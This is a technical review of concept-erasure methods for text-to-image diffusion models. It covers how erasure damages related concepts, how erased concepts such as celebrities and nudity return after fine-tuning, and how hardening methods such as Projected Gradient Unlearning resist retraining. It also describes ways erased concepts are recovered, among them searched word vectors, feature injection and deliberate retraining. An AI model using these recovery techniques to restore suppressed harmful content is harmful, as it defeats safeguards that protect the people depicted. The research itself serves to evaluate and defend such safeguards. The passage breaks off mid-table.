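Erasing a concept from a trained model can prevent more unwanted images than filtering them out of the training data. Retraining on filtered data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours and cut the number of flagged images from 796 to 417. Gandikota and colleagues reduced it to 134 by applying ESD-u to the unfiltered version 1.4.

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Version 1.4 produced 743 detections and version 2.1, whose developers filtered less strictly, produced 586, while 111 remained after MACE.

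Such counts depend on the settings. ESD reduced nudity by 83 percent in the original experiment, but by 64 percent when Gandikota and colleagues reran ESD-u on the same prompts for the UCE comparison. Both reductions are larger than the one filtering achieved.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to filtering. Versions 1.4 and 2.0 differ in more than the removal of explicit images, and results from a filter that misses some pictures are weak evidence of what a perfect one would do. Filtering also has side effects. Users complained that version 2.0 drew worse pictures, and Gandikota and colleagues cite work in which removing toxic content from training data introduced new biases. The counts don't show whether erasure removed the model's knowledge or only blocked the usual way of reaching it, which matters a great deal once users can train the model themselves.

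### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Erasing a concept harms related concepts more than unrelated ones. In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) erased "garbage truck" from Stable Diffusion, then generated 200 pictures of each of the other concepts they tested. The erasure harmed "boat", "car" and "bus" most and barely affected "women". Erasing "nudity" harmed "women", "men" and "person" but did not affect "garbage truck".

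Many erasure methods try to protect the rest of the model by preserving its output for a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. Bui and colleagues found that erasure hardly changes the output for neutral prompts, so preserving it does little for the concepts at risk. Preserving "road" while erasing "garbage truck" worked better than preserving an empty prompt.

Their own method looks for the concept at greatest risk before every training step:

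$$\min_\theta \max_{c_a}\; \|\epsilon_\theta(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_n)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(c_a) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_a)\|^2$$

The first term moves the unwanted concept $c_e$ towards a neutral one, $c_n$. The second works like DreamBooth's prior preservation, but replaces the class noun with $c_a$, the concept that has changed most so far. When Bui and colleagues searched for $c_a$ among text vectors without restriction, the search soon converged on plain backgrounds in the colour of the erased object, so they restricted it to real words. Of the strategies they compared, this one damaged other concepts least.

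*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Google, reports the broadest measurements. Its test, EraseBench, covers more than 100 concepts, grouped by how they are related. After erasing "cat", for example, the team asked for tigers and cheetahs, and after erasing one painter, they asked for painters with a similar style. The table gives the percentage of pictures that CLIP recognised as the requested concept.

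| | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |

MACE left other objects almost unaffected in Lu and colleagues' comparison, but in Amara and colleagues' it lowered the scores for similar objects by 18.6 points. Much of the difference comes from which other objects were tested. Lu and colleagues' other classes were mostly quite different from the erased one, such as cats when the erased class was "airplane", whereas a tiger shares most of its features with a cat. Amara and colleagues also used an empty prompt wherever a method needs a replacement concept, which may have put MACE at a disadvantage because it normally uses a broader category.

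UCE does the least damage to other concepts but also removes the least of the object it is meant to erase. Every method damages artists' styles more than objects. Two further methods, designed to resist prompts written to bring back an erased concept, reduced recognition of similar artists to 22.8 and 27.4 percent.

Even when the right animal appears, erasure may make the picture worse. After "cat" was erased, a model trained on human ratings scored pictures of related animals for freedom from distortions. The original model's pictures scored 87.7, while those from UCE, MACE and one of the hardened methods scored between 72 and 75. Typical faults were misplaced limbs and cropped bodies. Eleven people who compared 50 pairs of pictures also preferred the original model's quality to UCE's.

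Amara and colleagues then tried to repair the damage by adding tigers, panthers and other relatives of the cat to the list of concepts to preserve. Images of tigers improved but didn't fully recover, and each addition brought back more of the erased cat. The same trade-off appears in the two-artist calculation, where restoring 0.4 of one artist also brings back 0.32 of the other. Using "Post-Impressionism" as an anchor for Van Gogh didn't reliably help either.

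In one case, erasing a concept together with its synonyms distorted pictures of neighbouring concepts less than erasing the concept alone. The pictures scored 78.3 for freedom from distortions when the researchers erased the synonyms too, compared with 71.9 when they erased only the concept and 71.4 when they erased it with unrelated concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

One explanation for this damage is that neurons don't correspond neatly to concepts. A single neuron may respond to cats, to fur in general and to something unrelated, so changing it affects all three. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that represents a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, and an editor can change it without disturbing the others.

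Earlier methods left the autoencoder attached to the model and suppressed features during generation. This slows the model down, and anyone with the files can detach the autoencoder. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the autoencoder only to produce training targets.

1. They run existing autoencoders on four cross-attention blocks of the U-Net and look for features that are more active for prompts with the concept than for prompts without it.
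2. They select the block that contains the most telling feature.
3. They multiply the relevant features by a negative number, between $-5$ and $-9$ for the strongest feature, and convert the result back into an output for that block.
4. They train the block to give this corrected output for the concept's prompts and its original output for all others.

The autoencoder is then no longer needed. Step 4 uses a two-part loss like DreamBooth's, but it trains one block on recorded inputs and outputs, without running the whole model. This roughly halves the training time.

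The team tested the method on SDXL-Turbo, a fast model that needs one to four denoising steps, with nudity, Van Gogh, churches and parachutes as the concepts to erase. With four steps, classifiers judged the concept absent from 69 percent of pictures on average, compared with 45 percent for the best earlier method. With one step, the figures were 80 and 44 percent. ESD had no effect at one step, probably because it relies on changing many denoising steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD reached 73 percent, compared with 95 percent for the new method.

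The evidence for more precise erasure is weaker. On SDXL-Turbo at four steps, the new method changed unrelated pictures more than UCE did, with an FID of 30.5 against 25.0. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 its FID was also higher than UCE's, 82 against 65, though far lower than the 267 for an attached autoencoder. Xiahou and colleagues report better scores for preserving unrelated features inside the model, but they measure this with the same autoencoders and caution that doing so may favour their method. The model edited to erase nudity sometimes left out the person altogether.

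Some concepts also separate into features more cleanly than others. Suppressing one feature was enough to remove nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active features did not remove churches. The method did worse still on parachutes, which it erased in fewer than half of SDXL-Turbo's pictures.

Diffusion transformers such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev have no separate cross-attention blocks to edit in this way. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) introduces BLOCK, which instead modifies the narrow layer that passes the encoded prompt from the text encoder to the rest of the network. BLOCK replaces this layer with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but reproduces what the layer does while exposing its features. Each word activates 32 features. To erase a concept, BLOCK redirects the features for the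 concept's name so that they produce the output of an empty prompt.

Preparing the transcoder takes about 100 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and each erasure after that takes about a second. Erasing ten styles one at a time gives the same result as erasing them together, whereas UCE's results get worse as edits accumulate. Users can't detach the new layer as they could an add-on, but if the model is already public, they can still download the old layer.

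On FLUX.1-dev, BLOCK removed the target object in 93.2 percent of pictures and left 96.6 percent of other objects recognisable, compared with 87.5 and 82.3 percent for UCE. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, BLOCK preserved more of the other objects than UCE (93.0 percent against 82.2) but removed fewer of the target objects (68.0 percent against 84.5).

For styles, Kumar and colleagues' classifier recognised the requested style in only 31.8 percent of the unedited FLUX.1-dev's pictures, so a model with nothing erased would score about 68 percent for removal. They report scores of 88.6 percent for BLOCK and 67.4 percent for UCE, so by this measure BLOCK gained about 20 points and UCE had no effect. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, BLOCK scored 52.6 percent on styles that weren't in the transcoder's training data, compared with about 38 percent for the unedited model.

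## Why erased concepts return after further fine-tuning

When Gandikota and colleagues introduced ESD in 2023, they wrote that it removes concepts "permanently" and "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", so an erased model is safe to distribute. Elsewhere in the same paper, they said only that users can't easily circumvent it.

The claim that erasure is permanent is partly right, because users can't switch it off as they can a filter. But Gandikota and colleagues tested their models only right after erasure. Many people download open-weight models to train them further, so a permanent erasure would also have to survive fine-tuning.

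### Seven methods before and after ordinary fine-tuning

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased a concept from a model, fine-tuned the model on pictures that didn't show the concept and weren't meant to restore it, and checked whether it came back. They call such a return "concept resurgence". The experiment imitates a user who downloads a model with a concept erased and teaches it something else.

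They tested ESD, MACE, UCE and four other methods. SDD works much like ESD, and EraseDiff pursues a similar goal with a more elaborate optimisation. SalUn and Scissorhands (SHS) first find the weights that matter most for the concept and then train those. There were four tasks:

- **Celebrities.** Erase 100 people. A face-recognition program checks whether the model can still draw them.
- **Iron Man.** Erase one film character. A vision-language model judges whether he is in the picture.
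- **Objects.** Erase cars, ships and birds. CLIP checks for them.
- **Unsafe content.** Erase hate, harassment, violence and self-harm. A classifier flags inappropriate pictures.

The researchers fine-tuned on pictures from the same domain as the erased concept. After erasing celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of ten other celebrities. They used LoRA for most methods but trained all the weights for UCE, which made its test harder. The table shows the share of pictures with the erased concept before and after fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4.

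| | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.000 → 0.355 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.000 → 0.367 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.000 → 0.133 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
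| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.100 → 0.267 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

The celebrities erased with ESD came back almost completely. The program recognised 95 percent of them, compared with 96.5 percent in the original model's pictures when MACE's developers ran the same task earlier. This refutes the claim that erasure is permanent, at least for celebrities and objects.

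SalUn had barely erased the objects, so its rise from 0.831 to 0.913 is weak evidence of resurgence. The Iron Man scores are less certain because they come from only five prompts. MACE shows a clear resurgence only for celebrities, where the increase is large. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a modest resurgence for MACE on all four tasks, but its object score fell, and its increases for Iron Man and unsafe content are within the reported uncertainty.

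UCE's scores hardly changed on any task, but for unsafe content it had removed little to begin with. The researchers used only prompts that the test set's makers had rated at least 70 percent likely to give an inappropriate picture, and after UCE the model still gave one 65 percent of the time. That rate was already close to the original model's, so it couldn't rise much.

The results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 cover ESD, SDD and UCE on three of the tasks. ESD's celebrity score rose from 0.291 to 0.929 and its unsafe-content score from 0.155 to 0.780, but the Iron Man concept did not return. UCE's celebrity score again stayed near zero, and its unsafe-content score rose slightly, from 0.652 to 0.715.

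Resurgence can also happen quickly. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps were enough to cause some resurgence. With ESD, resurgence increased as the researchers erased more people or objects at once, but they didn't see this with the other six methods.

They also found what they call incidental resurgence, in which a fine-tuned model draws an erased object that the prompt didn't mention. For example, one model drew a car when asked for an airplane. This was rare, occurring in at most 0.8 percent of 2,000 prompts, for SDD, and never with three of the methods. Even 0.8 percent may be too high for a developer who has promised that a model can't produce something.

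### A second study with screened training pictures

The model could have relearned the erased concept if a few training pictures had contained it by accident. To guard against this, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, generated their training pictures with a different model, Stable Diffusion 3, and used a classifier to remove any that showed the concept.

George and colleagues erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it on ten other concepts in turn, starting with the most closely related. After erasing golf balls, they began with golf clubs and ended with piano keyboards. The table gives the share of pictures in which they detected the erased concept before and after fine-tuning on all ten. A dash means they reported no result.

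| | Original model | ESD | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 0.98 | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.00 → 0.15 | 0.01 → 0.11 |
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.18 → 1.00 | 0.28 → 0.49 | 0.00 → 0.05 |
| Pikachu | 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.39 | 0.03 → 0.24 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Van Gogh | 0.98 | 0.08 → 0.44 | – | 0.31 → 0.53 |
| Brad Pitt | 0.68 | 0.03 → 0.54 | 0.04 → 0.33 | 0.04 → 0.24 |
| Nudity | 0.95 | 0.24 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 0.70 | – |

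For most of these concepts, the ranking matches the first study's, with ESD least stable and UCE most stable. But UCE's Brad Pitt score still rose to about a third of the original model's. The CLIP similarity between these pictures and their prompts barely improved, so some may show a man who only resembles Pitt.

Nudity came back strongly under every method that had removed most of it. Even with Receler, which its developers trained to withstand prompts designed to bring a concept back, the detection rate rose from 0 to 0.61. George and colleagues still class MACE and Receler as having resisted revival here, because they count a concept as revived only if the CLIP score also comes close to the original model's, and with these two methods it didn't. The detection rate is surely more relevant to a developer who wants to keep nudity out of the pictures.

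Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, repeated this kind of test on golf balls and Van Gogh's style. Whether and how quickly the concepts returned depended on which layers ESD had changed. After ESD-u, which leaves cross-attention unchanged, golf balls returned once the model had been trained on 50 new pictures, and Van Gogh's style returned later in the series. After ESD-x, which changes only cross-attention, golf balls returned more slowly and Van Gogh's style stayed below the threshold for revival.

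Their explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that ESD-u changed, whereas ESD-x cuts the link between word and picture. That may hold for painters, but it can't be a general rule, because Suriyakumar and colleagues worked mainly with erasures in cross-attention and the celebrities they had erased still returned.

Results for the same method can also differ widely between teams. UCE left golf balls in 80 percent of pictures in Aladawi and colleagues' experiment, but in only 1 percent in George and colleagues' experiment. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that the settings and the format of the text vectors explain the difference.

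These papers report that concepts return after training on "unrelated" pictures, but most of those pictures have a lot in common with the erased concept even though they don't show it. For example, pictures of other celebrities also show faces, and pictures of golf clubs often include golf courses. It is less clear from these studies whether fine-tuning a model on pictures of your own dog would also bring back an erased actor.

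### Is resurgence inevitable?

To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a much simpler model, in which a single matrix $W$ turns the noisy picture $z_t$ into an estimate of the noise, $Wz_t$. Let $C$ be the set of directions that make up the erased concept and $S$ the set of directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights. Before fine-tuning, the erasure is perfect, so $W$ has no component in $C$. They conclude that some resurgence is "inevitable" whenever $S$ and $C$ overlap, however slightly.

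The argument uses two quantities. The overlap $\gamma$ runs from 0 (right angles) to 1, and $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures along the concept's directions. With the mixing formula $z_t = a_t z + b_t\epsilon$ from the first section, their proof gives a lower limit for the part of the weight change that lies in $C$:

$$\|P_C\,\Delta W\| \ge \frac{b_t\sqrt{\gamma}}{a_t^2\lambda + b_t^2}$$

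(The paper's main statement has twice this value, but the proof supports only the one above.)

We can illustrate this in two dimensions, with the horizontal axis representing the erased concept and the vertical axis everything else. Suppose fine-tuning pushes only in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The horizontal part is 0.6, so $\sqrt{\gamma} = 0.6$. At a noise level with $b_t = 0.5$, we have $b_t^2 = 0.25$ and $a_t^2 = 0.75$.

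The weights change by at least 0.3/(0.75 + 0.25) = 0.3 if the pictures have a variance of 1 along the horizontal axis, and by at least 0.3/(0.075 + 0.25) = 0.92 if the variance is only 0.1. The loss curves less in a direction where the pictures hardly vary, so the same push moves the weights about three times as far before the loss stops falling, and a small overlap can have a large effect.

But the formula doesn't show that resurgence is inevitable, because $\gamma$ is the *smallest* overlap of any direction in $S$ with the concept. Suppose fine-tuning also pushes in the direction $(0, 1)$. The two pushes together span the whole plane, including the vertical axis, which has no overlap with the concept. Then $\gamma = 0$, and the formula guarantees only that the change is at least zero, even though the first push overlaps with the concept as much as before. This happens whenever fine-tuning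 covers more independent directions than the concept does, which is probably almost always the case in a real network.

In this simple model, let $w$ be the weight that acts on the concept's axis. At $w = 0$ the slope of the loss is $-2b_t$ whatever the pictures show, so training always moves this weight, even with no overlap. But the weight can change without the concept returning. If the pictures don't vary along the axis, the best value is $w = 1/b_t = 2$. The model's estimate of the clean picture on that axis is then $(z_t - b_t w z_t)/a_t = 0$, so the model removes everything there, including the concept.

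The simple model also has no prompt, so it can't represent the link between a name and a face. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they don't know whether their analysis extends to nonlinear models. Their experiments also give evidence against the claim that erased concepts "inevitably" return, since UCE's Iron Man score was zero before and after fine-tuning.

### Steering away from a concept or removing it

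Further fine-tuning seems to recover erased concepts that were still in the model's weights, rather than teach them again. Photographs of ten celebrities contain no information about what a hundred others look like. If the model can draw those others again after fine-tuning on the photographs, it must have retained their faces.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a method might stop a model from drawing a concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt steers the model towards something else, and the model's knowledge of the concept can remain intact. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers the model towards the concept, but the model has become unlikely to produce it and draws something similar instead.

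An ordinary prompt doesn't distinguish these, because both give a normal picture without the concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues therefore tried several other ways to bring out the concept without retraining the network. In one, they used Textual Inversion to search for a word vector that would make the erased model draw the concept. In another, the original model did the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finished the picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept, averaged over ten objects and three art styles.

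| | Concept's name | Searched word vector | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Subtracted fine-tuning | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them. "Subtracted fine-tuning" is the task-vector method described earlier. Gradient ascent maximises the denoising loss on the concept. All six methods look successful in the first column, but the second shows that models edited with UCE and ESD-x can still draw the concept most of the time.

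The methods that best kept concepts erased after further fine-tuning also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. With gradient ascent, the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only about half the pictures, so part of the method's success may come from making the model worse at generating images in general.

Each of these tests also gives the model some help. Textual Inversion can teach a model a subject it has never seen, so finding a vector that works doesn't prove that the knowledge was there before. The original model's first ten steps determine much of the composition and colour. Comparing methods is more informative than any single score, since every erased model got the same help.

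Another test added extra noise during generation, with no other hint about the concept, and kept the image that best matched the concept's name. The concept was still recognisable in 21.9 percent of cases after erasure with UCE and 30.7 percent with ESD-x, compared with 2.7 percent with gradient ascent.

The researchers don't claim that every method fits neatly into one group. For example, subtracted fine-tuning withstood the search for a word vector, but when they masked part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, the model filled in the gap recognisably.

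In a related experiment, Shi, Wei and colleagues (*What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the features that distinguish, say, a cat from a dog in the original model. They then added those features to the erased model's internal activity while it generated a picture, without changing the prompt or the weights.

How often an erased concept returned depended heavily on the concept. Bicycles returned in every picture, whether they had been erased with ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE or MACE. Cats returned in 74 percent of pictures after ESD-x and 76 percent after UCE, but in only 10 percent after ESD-u. Nudity returned in 48 to 77 percent, depending on the method. Van Gogh's style returned in at most 15 percent and Monet's never returned, but Seurat's returned in most pictures. Randomly chosen features of the same strength rarely had any effect.

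Shi and colleagues caution that the added features come from the original model and carry information about the concept, so the erased model may be using those features rather than knowledge it had kept. They also chose the layers in two ways and report the better result for each case, which makes the numbers somewhat optimistic. In some pictures, only a texture or a part of the object came back.

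### Comparing with a model that never learned the concept

Tests for hidden knowledge of an erased concept can be misleading without a comparison to a model that never saw the concept. Experiments on small image classifiers show this, since it is easy to train a second classifier without the concept. The same comparison is expensive for image generators because it requires training a second model from scratch.

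In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget one class of pictures. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the network's internal features to see whether these still separated the forgotten class from the others.

| Accuracy on the forgotten class | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, probe |
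|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Trained again on random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 0.0 | 77.8 |
| Never saw the class | 0.0 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 85.2 |

Features learned from other pictures are often good enough to recognise a new class, so high probe accuracy alone does not show that a model retained knowledge of an erased class. On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy is 92.5 percent for the model after erasure and 77.4 percent for a model that never saw the class. Only the difference of about 15 points suggests that knowledge remained. On CIFAR-100, probe accuracy is higher for the model that never saw the class than for the models that supposedly hid their knowledge of it, so the probe gives no evidence of hidden knowledge there.

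*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports probe accuracies of 70 to 83 percent for four forgetting methods whose output accuracy was nearly zero. Those scores are close to what Gao and colleagues' model achieved on CIFAR-10 without training on the class. The experiments differ, but the overlap is a reason to be cautious about treating such scores as evidence that a model retains what it was meant to forget.

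The resurgence experiments are better evidence of retained knowledge than quick relearning is. General features of faces may help a model learn a new actor quickly, but the model can't work out what a particular actor looks like from those features alone if no fine-tuning image shows him.

### Why relearning starts near its goal

To draw a particular actor, a model needs features for the shape of his face, his hair and so on, and a link from his name to those features. It learns both from many pictures. Erasure only has to stop the name from producing the face. Once the link is broken, the erasure loss is low and does little to change the features themselves, especially since many of them are also used to draw other faces.

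After such suppression, the model is still close to its original state. Later training can restore the face by undoing a relatively small change rather than learning the face again, and it may do so as a side effect of learning something else.

This also suggests why UCE does so badly against a search for a word vector but so well under ordinary fine-tuning. A toy model shows how both can be true. Suppose a name produces the right face with strength $s + p_i$, where $s$ is shared by all celebrities and $p_i$ is specific to person $i$. At the start, $s = 1$ and every $p_i = 0$.

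Suppose a method trains the model to erase one person without protecting anyone else. The slope is the same for $s$ and $p_1$, so both fall by the same amount, to $s = 0.5$ and $p_1 = -0.5$. The erased person is now at 0, but everyone else has dropped to 0.5.

If the model is then fine-tuned on pictures of ten other celebrities, each with a target strength of 1, all the pictures raise $s$, but each person's pictures raise only that person's $p_i$. As a result, $s$ rises to about 0.95. The erased person's strength becomes 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, although none of these pictures showed them.

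If a method changes only the erased person's number, setting $p_1 = -1$ and leaving $s$ at 1, the other celebrities stay at full strength. Fine-tuning on them then has no lost strength to restore, so the erased person stays at 0. UCE comes close to this because its formula redirects chosen names and explicitly preserves others. The face remains in the network, however, and a newly found word vector can make the model generate it without the name.

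In the toy model, erasing more people at once lowers $s$ further and leaves each $p_i$ closer to zero, so more of each person comes back when $s$ recovers. That fits the finding that ESD's resurgence grows with the number of erased concepts. The toy model doesn't explain why the other methods showed no such trend, and it has only one shared number, while a real network has far more.

Suriyakumar and colleagues similarly think UCE is stable because it maps a name directly to a broader concept, such as "a person". MACE relies partly on trained adapters, whose effect may be easier to reverse. Even when the researchers fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers, which UCE had edited, the erased celebrities didn't return.

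The same asymmetry appears in language models. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) describes models that regain supposedly forgotten knowledge after fine-tuning on a few examples, even when the examples seem unrelated to that knowledge.

### Deliberate retraining and newer models

Deliberate retraining also restores erased concepts. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found this for ESD and UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) found it for several erasure methods on FLUX. UCE's stability under ordinary fine-tuning therefore makes accidental resurgence less likely but doesn't stop someone who wants the concept back. Deliberate retraining is a more serious problem than accidental resurgence for Gandikota and colleagues' original claim, which was about users who have the weights and want to get around the erasure.

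It is much less certain whether ordinary fine-tuning undoes erasure as easily in current models. The measurements of accidental resurgence described here all come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, which have separate cross-attention layers. Researchers have also tried far fewer erasure methods on the newer designs. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 22 earlier methods, of which 19 have been applied to the first generation of Stable Diffusion, five to FLUX and one to Stable Diffusion 3.

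The FLUX result shows that concepts can survive erasure in a diffusion transformer too, but not how often they would return by accident. In a model that uses the same weights for text and image tokens, it may be harder to change what one name does without changing anything shared. If so, the toy model would predict more resurgence, but this is still an untested guess.

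## Making models and images resist fine-tuning

Accidental resurgence and deliberate retraining both happen after the developer has lost control of the model. A defence therefore has to be built into the weights before release or added to the pictures before publication. Its value depends on which training it withstands, for how many steps and on which model, and on whether people can still fine-tune for ordinary purposes.

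### Projected Gradient Unlearning

Projected Gradient Unlearning (PGU) is a short extra round of training for a model that has already had a concept erased. Aladawi and colleagues adapted it from image classifiers and tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

1. Choose prompts for things that look like a golf ball but should stay in the model, such as a ping-pong ball, a pearl, a marble and an egg.
2. Run the erased model on noisy latents with these prompts and record the input vector $r$ that reaches each linear and convolutional layer.
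3. For each layer, add up the products $C = \sum r r^T$. The eigenvectors of $C$ are the directions that the recorded inputs share most. Keep the strongest ones until they account for a chosen fraction $\gamma$ of the total, usually between 0.5 and 0.9. They span the protected space, and the matrix $P$ projects any input onto it.
4. Train for another 100 steps. At each step, compute the slope $G$ of the loss for the layer's weights, remove the part that lies in the protected space, and use what is left: $G_\perp = G - GP$.

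For a model erased with ESD, step 4 uses the ESD loss again. Every update $\Delta W$ then satisfies $\Delta W P = 0$, so any input $r$ in the protected space gives $\Delta W r = \Delta W P r = 0$. The extra erasure changes only how the layer responds to the part of an input outside this space, so the layer responds as before to the part of the ping-pong ball input inside it.

### Can a projection bind later training?

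Aladawi and colleagues write that PGU ensures later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure, but their algorithm uses the projection matrix $P$ only during the developer's 100 steps. $P$ isn't part of the released model, and a user's software fine-tunes with ordinary gradients. Any protection must come from the weights those 100 steps produced.

This could still work to some extent. For a linear layer, the gradient for a single input $r$ is $G = e\,r^T$, where $e$ is the error at the layer's output. Training on $r$ therefore changes the layer's response only to inputs that overlap with $r$. If a user's pictures produce inputs mostly inside the protected space, training on them barely changes the extra erasure, which lies outside that space.

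As a toy example, let the response $w \cdot x$ measure how strongly a layer contributes to drawing a small white ball. The input $x$ is $(1, 0)$ for ping-pong balls and $(0.8, 0.6)$ for golf balls, and erasing the golf ball has set $w$ to $(0, 0)$. A user then fine-tunes on ping-pong balls until the response to them is 1. This changes only the first weight, so $w$ becomes $(1, 0)$ and the response to golf balls rises to 0.8. If PGU had first moved the second weight to $-1$, the same fine-tuning would give $w = (1, -1)$ and a golf-ball response of $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$.

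In the same example, however, fine-tuning that pushes the first weight well above 1 still brings the golf ball back, and training on pictures of golf balls changes the second weight directly. Adam weakens the argument further because it rescales the change to each weight separately, so its steps don't stay within the directions of the inputs. We should therefore expect PGU to delay accidental resurgence but do much less against deliberate retraining, which Aladawi and colleagues didn't test.

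For UCE and Receler, step 4 uses the ordinary denoising loss on the retained prompts. Much of that loss's gradient lies in the space that PGU then removes, so little of the gradient is left for training.

### What PGU achieved

Aladawi and colleagues reused George and colleagues' staged test, with up to 500 pictures over ten stages. They counted a concept as revived if a classifier recognised it in at least 30 percent of pictures and the CLIP score came within 0.02 of the original model's. They compared PGU with Meta-Unlearning, a slower method that Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*. The table gives results for both methods applied on top of ESD-u.

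| | ESD-u alone | With PGU | With Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, first revival | Stage 6 | None | Stage 7 |
| Van Gogh, highest recognition | 71.4% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| Golf ball, first revival | Stage 1 | Stage 4 | None |
| Golf ball, highest recognition | 75.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| Time to apply | – | About 6 minutes | About 2 hours |
| Graphics memory | – | About 12 GB | Over 40 GB |

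PGU eliminated the revival of Van Gogh's style only by this definition. Recognition rose from about 5 percent right after erasure to 28.6 percent, just under the threshold.

The result also depends on $\gamma$. Van Gogh's style stayed below the threshold at 0.5 and 0.7 but returned at stage 8 with 0.3 or 0.9. For the golf ball, 0.9 was the best setting, and the concept returned at stage 3 with the recommended default of 0.7. Even the weak projection at 0.3 somewhat delayed the return of both concepts, so part of the benefit may come from the 100 extra steps of erasure.

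The choice of retained prompts matters in the way the toy example suggests. When Aladawi and colleagues used prompts for tennis balls, footballs and basketballs, which are in the same category but look different, the golf ball returned at stage 2 instead of stage 4.

PGU made no difference to golf balls erased with ESD-x, which came back at stage 4 either way. It also can't fix an erasure that failed in the first place. Aladawi and colleagues think PGU suits styles because a style is spread over many layers, while an object is more concentrated, but results from one style and one object aren't enough to establish that.

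They don't measure how well a hardened model learns a new subject. Hardening should impair this learning only slightly if the subject resembles the retained concepts, since PGU mostly preserves the model's response to those, but that needs testing.

### Meta-Unlearning

Meta-Unlearning simulates the retraining it is meant to resist. While ordinary erasure continues, each round adds three steps.

1. Copy the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tune the copy briefly on pictures of the erased concept.
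2. Measure the copy's denoising loss on that concept and on harmless pictures.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the copy's loss on the concept is high and its loss on the harmless pictures has gone up.

Let $g_c$ be the slope of the loss on the concept and $g_r$ the slope on harmless pictures. For one simulated step of size $\tau$, the adjustment approximately minimises

$$-L_c(\theta) + \tau\,\|g_c\|^2 + \tau\zeta\; g_c \cdot g_r$$

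where $L_c$ is the loss on the concept and $\zeta$ is a constant. The second term makes $g_c$ small, so that later training on the concept starts with only a weak push. The third makes the two slopes point in opposing directions, so that a step which improves the erased concept damages related harmless ones. Gao, Pang and colleagues call this "self-destruct". For example, a model can't draw nudity well if it forgets how to draw people while relearning it.

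The second term may help less than the formula suggests, because the size of Adam's steps depends little on the size of the slope.

The researchers tested Meta-Unlearning on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity as the erased concept. Each table cell gives the percentage of pictures that a detector flagged, first for the ordinary erased model and then for the one with Meta-Unlearning. The detector flagged 97 percent of the original model's pictures.

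| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | 50 steps on explicit pictures | 300 steps on explicit pictures | 300 steps on harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
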